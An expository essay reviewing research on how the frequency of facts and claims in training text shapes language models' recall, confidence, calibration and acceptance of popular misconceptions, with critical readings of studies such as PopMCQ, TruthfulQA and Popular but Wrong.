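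Even accurate sources can mislead if they report some things more than others. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1978 study in which people estimated how often various causes of death occur. Stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but the media covered homicide far more, which distorted people's estimates.

### The recognition heuristic

In a well-known example, familiarity helps people judge city sizes. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) studied what they call the recognition heuristic, in which people who recognise only one of two things infer that it scores higher on whatever they are judging. When asked whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants, German students, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than American students who knew both cities. The rule works here because foreign newspapers write more about larger cities, so people abroad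 are more likely to have heard of them.

Knowing less can make someone more accurate. Suppose a person recognises five of ten cities, which make 45 pairs. In 25 pairs they recognise exactly one city, and suppose that picking it is right 80% of the time. In ten pairs they recognise both cities, and suppose their other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time. In the remaining ten they recognise neither and guess. Their overall accuracy is (20 + 6 + 5) / 45, or 69%. Someone who recognises all ten cities can never use recognition to choose, and scores 60%.

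The advantage of recognition depends on a link between fame and the quantity in question. Daniel Oppenheimer found in experiments that people set recognition aside when they know that a place is famous for reasons unrelated to its size, as Chernobyl is for its nuclear accident. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) report in their review, *The recognition heuristic*, that a substantial proportion of people consistently rely on recognition even when they have evidence pointing the other way. This leads them to worse judgments only when that evidence is the better guide.

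The rule also works only when someone recognizes some options but not others. A large language model's training data includes nearly every city, author and battle that a user is likely to mention, so recognition alone would rarely separate two candidate answers. The model would have to rely on degrees of familiarity, as people seem to do when they estimate the populations of cities they know. How well that works depends on how closely familiarity tracks the truth.

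### Models recall frequent facts more accurately

On factual questions, familiarity predicts whether a model is right. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its correct answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when the count was around ten and more than 55% when it was around 10,000.

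The document counts are rough, because in a sample of 300 documents only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had something relevant. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder.

To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document they had counted for those questions and retrained the model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents and barely changed on those that had had few, which the first model already answered badly. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model was slightly worse overall, but a general decline would not easily explain why accuracy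 fell most on the facts that had been most frequent.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. They wrote 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. On the 4,000 least popular, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that size mainly improved recall of popular facts. Popularity was a poor predictor of accuracy on some kinds of question, such as which country a place is in, probably because models can often guess the answer from the name.

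These models are now several generations old, but the pattern has survived. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked whether the references existed, and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. In 37 of the models, scores tended to be higher on topics with a larger literature. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

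score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model with 70 billion parameters would score about 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.57 on one with a million. To make up for a literature a tenth of the size, a model would need about twice as many parameters. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores.

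Part of this may reflect how many right answers exist. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the 38 models, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Finding ten real references is harder when only 32 exist, however often each one appears in the training text. Comparing citation counts avoids some of this difficulty. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. Larger models recall more of the less-cited work. These models differ in both size and training data, so the study can't establish cause the way Kandpal's retraining did.

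The newest evidence changes the explanation for mistakes about rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer, or the same passage ending in a direct question. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

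| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Known without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The model had stored nearly all the facts, but it had much more trouble retrieving the rare ones. Reasoning before answering helped most where retrieval was weakest, and cut the gap between rare and popular facts from about 21 points to 12.5. Mallen and colleagues' conclusion that increasing model size does little to improve recall of rare facts therefore needs revising. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out by reasoning fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

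A model's difficulty in retrieving an answer is weak evidence that the answer is false, or even that the model never learned it. If a user offers the right answer about something obscure, the model may well have that fact stored even though it failed to produce it. Calderon and colleagues found something similar with reverse questions. Most models did worse on these than on direct questions when they had to supply the answer themselves, but not when they could choose from a list.

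These studies show that a model is more likely to recall a true answer if it is frequent, not that a frequent answer is likely to be true. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mentioned the correct answer, and the other studies used the popularity of a subject or the size of its literature. None of them counted how often a rival wrong answer appeared, so they leave open how models treat popular wrong answers. A result from Smith and colleagues hints that a model may fall back on what is frequent when it lacks the facts. Qwen3 8B, one of the weaker models, invented references with a first author called Smith on all 24 topics.

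### Copies are not independent witnesses

How often a claim appears is good evidence of its truth when each occurrence comes from someone who found out separately. Suppose sources answering a yes-or-no question are each right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each independent source multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it gives by 7/3, so ten that agree make the odds about 4,800 to 1. If nine of the ten copied the first without checking, only the first adds evidence, and the odds are 7 to 3.

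Copying can even reverse which answer the evidence favours. Suppose nine sources say yes, all copied from one original, and three others say no, each after its own investigation. Treating all twelve as independent gives odds of about 160 to 1 in favour of yes. Counting the nine copies as one source gives odds of 49 to 9 in favour of no, or a probability of 84%. A copy does carry some evidence if the person making it is more likely to pass on a truth than a falsehood, for instance because they checked it first. But much of the web is text that people reposted without checking.

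In pretraining, a sentence that appears ten times in the training text counts ten times, even if the copies contain no new information. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, on text whose contents they controlled. The model recalled about 80% of facts that appeared 100 times and almost none that appeared fewer than 15 times. The researchers then trained it on facts that followed a general pattern, along with some exceptions. When each fact appeared once, the model learned all the regular facts and about 80% of the exceptions. With ten copies of each exception, it learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the regular facts dropped to about 90%.

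Developers can reduce the problem by deleting duplicates from the training text. They also try not to show a model the same example more than once, as Chang and Bergen (2023) note in *Language Model Behavior*. These steps bring the number of times a claim appears closer to the number of independent sources for it, but deduplication works best on copies that are nearly word for word. A hundred articles paraphrasing the same mistaken press release would mostly survive, so someone who wants to flood the web with a claim has good reason to vary the wording. Filtering out low-quality pages also changes the counts, and it could remove either a widespread error or the one obscure page that corrects it.

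Using several collections of text protects less than one might hope. Kandpal and colleagues compared five datasets that different teams had assembled in different ways. One consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, another was a filtered general crawl of the web, and a third was Wikipedia. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each dataset, and the rank correlations between datasets ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

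Even datasets with no documents in common will be similar in some ways, because people write more about Paris than about a small town. A fact that is common in one dataset will tend to be common in the others, and the same is probably true of an error that many websites share. If several models trained on different datasets give the same answer, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

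## Are models surer of common answers, even wrong ones?

Models recall frequent facts more accurately, so a model may be surer of familiar answers only because they are more often right. Researchers can separate familiarity from correctness by checking whether confidence still rises with familiarity among wrong answers alone.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, studied this with three sets of questions, about who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and where a basketball player was born (13,309). They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and measured confidence in an answer as the arithmetic mean of its token probabilities. The models were badly overconfident. On the song questions, Qwen2.5 32B averaged 84% confidence but got only 18.5% of its answers right.

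Ni and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate familiarity. They measured the popularity of a person or place by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages that link to it. They also counted joint mentions, which are Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. For example, if a model names the wrong director for a film, they counted the articles that mention both the film and that director.

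The three measures overlap, because famous directors tend to make famous films. Ni and colleagues therefore used partial rank correlations. They ranked the answers on every measure, removed from the ranks whatever the other two popularity measures could predict, and correlated what was left with confidence. The results for joint mentions, using wrong answers only, were:

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
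|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.27 | +0.46 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2 7B | +0.18 | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.50 | +0.66 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.20 | +0.22 | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.22 | +0.25 | |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.23 | +0.24 | |

On films and songs, every model was more confident in a wrong name when that name appeared with the film or song in more articles. Most of the correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.22, for example, accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in confidence. The correlations did not weaken as Qwen2.5 grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but this is only one family of models, and a 32-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

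The popularity of the answer itself mattered less consistently. On films, the open models were surer of a wrong answer when the director it named was better known (0.19 to 0.31), but GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly less sure (−0.11).

For basketball players, the effect of joint mentions disappeared. Ni and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variation, because a player and a city seldom appear in the same article and the typical wrong answer had only one or two joint mentions. The popularity of the city given as the answer had no consistent effect either, but the models were somewhat surer of a wrong birthplace when the player named in the question was well known (about 0.16).

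### How popular the wrong answers are

*Popular but Wrong* also reports that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones. This is clear in the basketball questions, where 69% to 79% of the wrong cities the open models gave were more popular than the true birthplace. The models got only 4% to 13% of these questions right, and they seem to have guessed big cities.

The evidence is weaker for films and songs. Between 44% and 64% of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the right one, and about half would be if popularity made no difference. When GPT-3.5 Turbo named the wrong director, the typical wrong name had 5 Wikipedia links, compared with 21 for the typical right one. Only 5% to 16% of the open models' wrong answers had more joint mentions than the right answer.

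The evidence for the two halves of the title therefore comes mostly from different questions. On basketball questions, the models favoured popular wrong answers but weren't reliably surer of the more popular ones. On film and song questions, they were surer of wrong answers with more joint mentions, but those answers rarely had more joint mentions than the correct ones.

### Correcting confidence with popularity

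Ni and colleagues then used popularity to correct the models' confidence. For each model and set of questions, they trained a small neural network that used the model's confidence and the three popularity measures to predict whether an answer was right. They trained it on half the questions and tested it on the other half. The average ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

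Popularity contributed almost nothing to the lower ECE. The same network reached an ECE of 0.052 when it received only the model's confidence, because it could learn that the confidence scores were too high and scale them down. Popularity did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as adding joint mentions raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

It did so because right answers had more joint mentions than wrong ones, even when the models were similarly confident in both. Ni and colleagues sorted the open models' answers into four bands by confidence. Averaged across models, right answers in each band had 10 to 16 more joint mentions than wrong ones for films, and 12 to 32 more for songs.

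Among answers held with equal confidence, those with more joint mentions were more likely to be right, so the models seem to have given this cue too little weight. Suppose instead that a model gave it too much weight, and held two answers at 80%, one mainly because the film and the director often appear together and the other because of better evidence. The first kind of answer would then be wrong more often. Most of the models' overconfident mistakes on films and songs were names that rarely appeared with the subject.

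However, the count is an unusually good cue because using it is close to looking up the answer. A film's Wikipedia article normally names the director, so if a film and a director never appear in the same article, the answer is probably wrong. With the Wikipedia counts, Ni and colleagues raised the share of answers they could correctly sort into right and wrong from 77.1% to 83.7%. When they asked the models to estimate popularity themselves, the share rose only to 79.0%.

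### What these correlations leave open

Wikipedia counts are only a stand-in for exposure in training, and a correlation doesn't show that exposure causes confidence. A person mentioned alongside a film in several articles may be its producer or its star. If a model wrongly names the producer as the director, its confidence may reflect partial knowledge of the producer's real connection to the film rather than familiarity alone. To test whether exposure causes confidence, researchers would have to change how often a wrong pairing appears in the training text, retrain the model and measure its confidence in that pairing. In their retraining experiment, Kandpal and colleagues measured only accuracy.

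The way Ni and colleagues measured confidence may also favour familiar names. Suppose a model gives the first token of a director's name a probability of 0.5. If the name is famous, the model might give the rest of it a probability of 0.98, for an average of 0.74. If the name is rare and hard to spell, the rest might get only 0.7, for an average of 0.60. The model's measured confidence is higher for the famous name, even though it is equally sure who directed the film in both cases.

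### Famous wrong options in a multiple-choice test

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because the model answers with a letter. They also let researchers change how popular the wrong options are without changing the question.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, PopMCQ, built from 12,210 existing questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, ranging from famous to obscure, and the researchers scored the popularity of every answer by the page views of its Wikipedia article. They then made several versions of each question with different wrong options, including a "popular trap", where all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer, and a reverse version, where all three are less popular. In one trap, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the right answer,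 Marie de' Medici, whose article has fewer views.

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong answers. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, correctness had a correlation of −0.89 with the popularity of the chosen option. They also gave five models multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly without options. In 99.8% of the errors, the model chose an option more popular than the correct one.

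The design of the trap forces both results. Every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so every error goes to a more popular option. The same would be true of a model that picked letters at random, and it would also show a strong negative correlation.

A fairer test is whether models score lower when the right answer is the least popular option than when it is the most popular:

| Models and questions | Right answer least popular | Right answer most popular |
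|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, multi-step questions | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multi-step questions | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, multi-step questions | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-step questions | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Average of 22 open models, all four question sets | 43.8% | 43.3% |

Popularity made almost no difference on average for the open models. On the largest set, 9,584 simple questions about people, places and works, 19 of the 22 models did better in the trap than in the reverse version. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 73.4% in the trap and 57.1% in the reverse version. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a trap may be easy because a world-famous wrong option may have little to do with the question, so a model can rule it out more easily than an obscure but plausible one.

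When a question didn't have three wrong answers less popular than the right one, Abdallah and colleagues used randomly chosen wrong answers in the reverse version. This probably happened often, because many right answers are obscure, and it would make the two versions more alike than they should be.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about nine points worse in the trap. Until someone repeats the test, this is only a hint that famous wrong options attract them, because the reported figures for these models are inconsistent. The right answer in a trap is always the least popular of the four options, so no choice can be both right and among the two most popular. Yet Abdallah and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 58.7% of the time and chose one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time, which adds up to about 109%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the total is 107.5%.

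Abdallah and colleagues also argue that about 29% of the trap errors can't be due to ignorance, because the same model answered the same question correctly in the reverse version. These errors made up 14.2% of all answers on the largest question set. But the models averaged 51.0% correct in the trap version of that set and 44.6% in the reverse version, so about 20.6% of answers must have been right in the trap and wrong in the reverse. Replacing three of the four options changes many answers, whichever options are more popular.

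A version where the right choice is "None of the above" gives better evidence of a preference for famous names. The wrong options are one very popular name and two unpopular ones. The models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the right option 11% of the time, which leaves an average of about 27.5% for each unpopular name. All three names are wrong, so the design doesn't favour either kind. The result suggests a mild preference for the famous name, although that name may sometimes have been the most plausible.

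### Confidence in the popular options

The models' confidence in an option hardly depended on its popularity. Abdallah and colleagues grouped the answers to the multi-step trap questions by the popularity of the chosen option, relative to the most popular option in the same question. The figures are averages over the 22 open models:

| Popularity of the chosen option | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
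| Low (up to 0.3) | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Medium (0.3 to 0.7) | 57.2% | 56.5% |
| High (above 0.7) | 52.4% | 3.5% |

Abdallah and colleagues interpret the last row as overconfidence linked to familiarity. However, accuracy is low in that row because a highly popular option in a trap is almost always wrong by design. Confidence also doesn't rise down the table, as it should if familiarity made the models surer.

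On the largest question set, in the trap version, 21 of the 22 models were surer when they chose less popular options. In the reverse version, all 22 were slightly surer when they chose more popular ones. So in both versions, models tended to be surer when they chose the kind of option that was right.

This contrasts with the results for films and songs, possibly because the researchers measured confidence differently. A familiar name can raise the average probability of its own tokens, but it can't make the letter B more predictable in the same way. Part of the link that Ni and colleagues found may therefore reflect how predictable a name is rather than the model's confidence that the answer is true. The studies also used different questions and models, so comparing them can't show whether the confidence measure explains the contrast.

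### Removing popularity from the answer

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias. It treats the probability a model gives each option as the product of a preference for popular things and a belief independent of popularity, and is meant to divide out the preference.

To do this, PopDebias estimates the strength of the bias, b, from the popularity of the options and the model's confidence in its first choice. Abdallah and colleagues fit this estimate on a tenth of the questions, using the right answers. PopDebias then multiplies each option's probability by

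1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most popular option)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In their worked example, b is 0.732 and the right answer is C:

| Option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Original probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Multiplier | 0.268 | 0.523 | 0.722 | 0.682 |
| Corrected probability | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

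The choice changes from A to C. A final step moves all four probabilities towards 25%, and moves them further when the model was confident and the bias estimate is high.

PopDebias raised the open models' average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the least popular option would score 100% in the trap. With randomly chosen wrong options, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 49.6%. Even then, the right answers were often less popular than the wrong ones GPT-4o had written, so discounting popular options would tend to help whether or not the models had a bias.

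### Associations rather than fame

Fame may be too crude a measure of familiarity. Einstein's fame could have no effect on a model that still strongly associates him with relativity. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes many errors to such associations. In one example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because that is the usual advice in text about short distances, although the car has to be there to be washed.

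In their account, a model picks out a cue in the prompt (the distance or the car wash) and then retrieves a task that goes with it. A shortcut is a pairing of cue and task that is more frequent in the training text than the right one. Under their assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly

(frequency of the shortcut / frequency of the right pairing) × (probability of the wrong answer given the shortcut / probability of the right answer given the right pairing)

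If the shortcut is nine times as frequent and the second ratio is 1, the wrong answer is nine times as likely as the right one.

The crucial assumption is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two pairings, which makes frequency decisive almost by definition. Hu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where the prompt can shift the odds, but only by a limited factor. If the prompt favours the right pairing by a factor of five, the wrong answer in the example still leads by nine to five. If the factor is ten, the right answer wins. The theory explains how frequency could override evidence in the prompt, but only experiments can show how often it does.

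Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then add a fact that rules one of them out. When models had to choose between the two names, their error rates ranged from 2.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro with little reasoning) to 37.2% (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning). Many of these errors occurred even though the model knew the relevant facts. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 699 errors, and for 61% of them it correctly answered separate questions about the decisive fact for both scientists.

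In every setting, every model chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fame were the shortcut. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the wrong scientist 8.2% of the time when that scientist was more famous, and 13.5% of the time otherwise. This agrees with PopMCQ, where famous wrong options were often easier to reject. Models probably have more information about famous people, including which facts don't apply to them.

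Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a particular person and a particular award, institution or field. That would fit the finding that joint mentions predict confidence in wrong answers about songs better than the performer's fame does. But Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often these links appear in training text, so their frequency explanation remains untested.

Their study provides little evidence about confidence, except in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that use a model's uncertainty to detect errors barely beat chance on Llama's answers about scientists, with AUROCs from 0.528 to 0.580. So the model was often about as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones.

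Frequency seems to matter most when the context gives a model little other information. When Hu and colleagues added profiles of both scientists to the prompt, most of the errors disappeared, and no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong. Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026), in *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar effect on single words. Models that fill in masked text gave rare tokens lower probabilities on average than common ones, but the gap narrowed as the models saw more of the surrounding text.

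### Less-documented cultures

If confidence closely followed familiarity, models should have low confidence on subjects that their training text seldom covers. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local history, customs, beliefs and expressions. Native speakers wrote the questions in 11 languages, using local sources. An audit found direct English-language evidence for the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

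Chen and colleagues tested calibration by asking models to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 34.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, had an ECE of 39.1, and Qwen3-Next had 68.2.

Exposure seems to affect what models know about these subjects. On the French questions, a small model trained largely on French text scored 13.1%, compared with 3.6% for a general multilingual model of the same size. Chen and colleagues also describe a common error in which a model recognises the region or topic but substitutes an answer that is better known worldwide. However, they didn't measure the popularity of these substitutes or compare models' confidence in them with their confidence in other errors.

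High confidence in obscure material counts against a simple link between familiarity and confidence. The models may have been responding to something more general, such as a familiar language or topic, or they may report high confidence about almost everything. Developers' choices also matter. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to commit to an answer on 38.8% of the questions and was right on 64.5% of the rest, whereas GPT-5.5 declined on only 1.7% and was right on 56.1% of the rest.

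The MSQA results also don't show that models are more overconfident about less-documented cultures than about others. Models are generally overconfident on hard questions, and the MSQA questions were designed to be hard. While building the test, Chen and colleagues tried each question five times on three models, and reviewers could revise or replace the questions that the models usually got right. Removing such questions lowers the models' accuracy but not necessarily their confidence. To separate the effect of culture from that of difficulty, a study would need to compare calibration on equally hard questions about well-documented and poorly documented cultures. Chen and colleagues report calibration only for each model as a whole.

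## Do models confidently repeat popular misconceptions?

Questions about local customs show what a model does when it has seen little text on a subject. With popular misconceptions, the model has seen plenty of text, but much of it may repeat the same mistake.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The questions test for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they have a high probability in its training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered that knuckle-cracking may lead to arthritis, probably repeating what people write. Its answer of 14,812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643) was a different kind of error, caused by a failure to learn multiplication.

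The way Lin and colleagues chose their questions lowered GPT-3's score. They tried a first batch on the largest version of the model and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more, which they didn't try on the model. A low score on questions chosen this way doesn't show how often GPT-3 is wrong in general. The same is true of people's scores on the misleading questions for which Koriat found them surer of the wrong answer.

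The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 wrote that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version wrote that you would have seven years of bad luck.

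Lin and colleagues' explanation was that a larger model predicts its training text more accurately, which should help it with arithmetic but also make it more likely to repeat a false answer that people often write.

Larger models did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test as well as when writing their own answers. The multiple-choice score was the probability a model gave to the true answers, as a share of the probability it gave to all the listed answers. Larger models therefore tended to give false answers a bigger share of the probability than smaller models did. Small models might have seemed more truthful in their written answers because they said so little, since "No comment" counted as truthful and larger models gave more informative answers. But that can't explain the multiple-choice results, because models could not decline to answer.

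Two results suggest that the false answers don't come from a quirk in how GPT-3 handled the questions' wording. Larger GPT-Neo/J models were also less truthful than smaller ones, although Lin and colleagues hadn't used them to choose the questions. And when the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. This makes imitation of the training text the most likely explanation, but the researchers didn't count how often the false answers appear in that text.

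### What later training changed

Training models on human feedback soon improved the scores. Lin and colleagues reported that newer systems such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained this way to follow instructions, did better than GPT-3 but still much worse than the person.

Larger models have also stopped doing worse, and by 2025 scores were rising with size even among base models, which have had only pretraining. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, so later training seems to explain much of the improvement, but not all. Some models may also have seen the benchmark's answers in their training text. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes a similar change, in which reasoning and truthfulness trade off below a critical model size and improve together above it. All the frontier models it covers are above that size.

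*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) reports that recent models come close to human performance on a revised version of TruthfulQA. The public leaderboard it cites is a poor guide to the best systems. In May 2026, the top score there was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small IBM model.

### Choosing the right answer without the question

A high score on TruthfulQA may not require much knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues report that Turner and Kurzeja found a model could do well on the original multiple-choice version without reading the questions. Many of the wrong options overlapped. For example, the claim that miracles can turn water into wine implies that water can be turned into wine, so if both are listed and only one option is correct, it can't be the one about miracles. A model could also pick the option least like the others. On 256 of the questions, a simple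 decision tree using both methods could in theory reach 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. A working version reached about 67%.

The benchmark's creators replied with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They also argued that models had probably not been using the tricks, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the full list. That is weak evidence, since a model guessing between two options would score 50% on average. But scores on the two versions were closely correlated, and the new format prevents both tricks.

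It leaves other cues in place. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small language model learned to pick the right answer 83% of the time from the two options alone, without the question. The model may have relied partly on knowledge rather than such cues, because a model that knows broken mirrors don't bring bad luck can reject that answer without seeing the question.

Namjoo and colleagues' own test rules out such knowledge, because their classifier uses only six features of an answer's form, which measure negation, hedging, and the number, length and variety of its words. It still classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, mainly because true answers contained more negation. This is partly to be expected, since the right reply to a question based on a misconception is often "no". But a model that had only learned to deny things would also do well.

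To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the same kind of classifier scored 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked similarly on the cleaned and full sets (correlation 0.915). Surface cues therefore probably don't explain most of the differences between those models, though they could still have raised all the scores.

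The researchers also had a language model write 131 pairs in which the false answer looked like a typical debunking and the true one was a plain assertion. They trained classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the internal representations of several language models. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B was right on only 26.7% of these pairs after training on the full TruthfulQA benchmark, and on 45.0% after training on the cleaned version. Training on TruthfulQA had evidently led it to classify answers that sounded like debunkings as true, even when they were false.

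### Psychology and autism myths

Newer studies ask models directly whether they accept a myth. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) gave four models 50 popular myths about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. People accepted 63% in one set of answers and 51% in another.

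Every claim on the list was supposed to be false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The test needed true statements that sound like myths to show whether the models could tell true claims from false ones. A few items are also debatable, including the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people.

The models generally accepted more of the myths when the user began with "I truly believe". In another test, Koopman and Zuccon had the models write a passage supporting each myth, then included it in the prompt as information. With these passages, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%.

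Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, reached the opposite conclusion about autism. They gave 18 myths and 10 true statements, two of which were repeats, to 178 people in Spain and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025. They report error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models.

The 36.2% figure for people doesn't match their item-by-item results. On average, people agreed with about 22% of the myths and failed to agree with about 28% of the true statements, so no average of the two could reach 36.2%. Their average agreement with all 26 distinct statements, true and false, was about 37%, which is much closer. If the reported rates measure agreement with all the statements, a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. A model that agreed with every true statement and a fifth of the myths would score about 45%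 but be more accurate than the people.

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel don't give the models' results for each statement, so readers can't check this explanation. They also scored people and models differently, counting a person's answer of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement but converting the models' replies into percentages of agreement. Until someone repeats the comparison with the same scoring for both, the study is weak evidence that models agree with more autism myths than people do.

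### Does it matter how often text debunks a myth?

Models might reject the psychology myths because their training data contains more text refuting the myths than supporting them, as Koopman and Zuccon suggest. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel report that models did better on widely refuted autism myths, such as that screen use causes autism, than on myths about autistic people's emotional lives, and they give a similar reason. Neither study measured how often the training text debunks each myth.

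The closest test comes from Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, who studied 12 disputed medical claims. They searched public training datasets for documents that mentioned both parts of a claim, such as vaccines and autism, and had GPT-4o judge whether a sample of them supported or opposed it. These are some of their estimates for Dolma, the dataset behind the OLMo models:

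| Claim | Support, among documents that took a side | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride in water raises cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

None of the three models with public training data denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest shares of supporting documents. If the number of supporting documents were decisive instead, models should endorse the vaccine–autism claim far more readily than the one about magnets. Across all 12 claims, a model's tendency to endorse a claim correlated at 0.28 with the share of supporting documents and −0.20 with their number. These correlations are what we would expect if debunking matters, but with only 12 claims they could easily be due to chance. The three models are also small and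 old.

The phrasing of the question made a clearer difference. When Jia and colleagues asked whether there was any evidence for a claim, four general-purpose models supported it in 10% of replies. When they asked how the supposed effect works, which presupposes the claim, the models supported it in 31%.

*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models tended to call a statement false less often when its estimated frequency was higher, but this analysis was exploratory.

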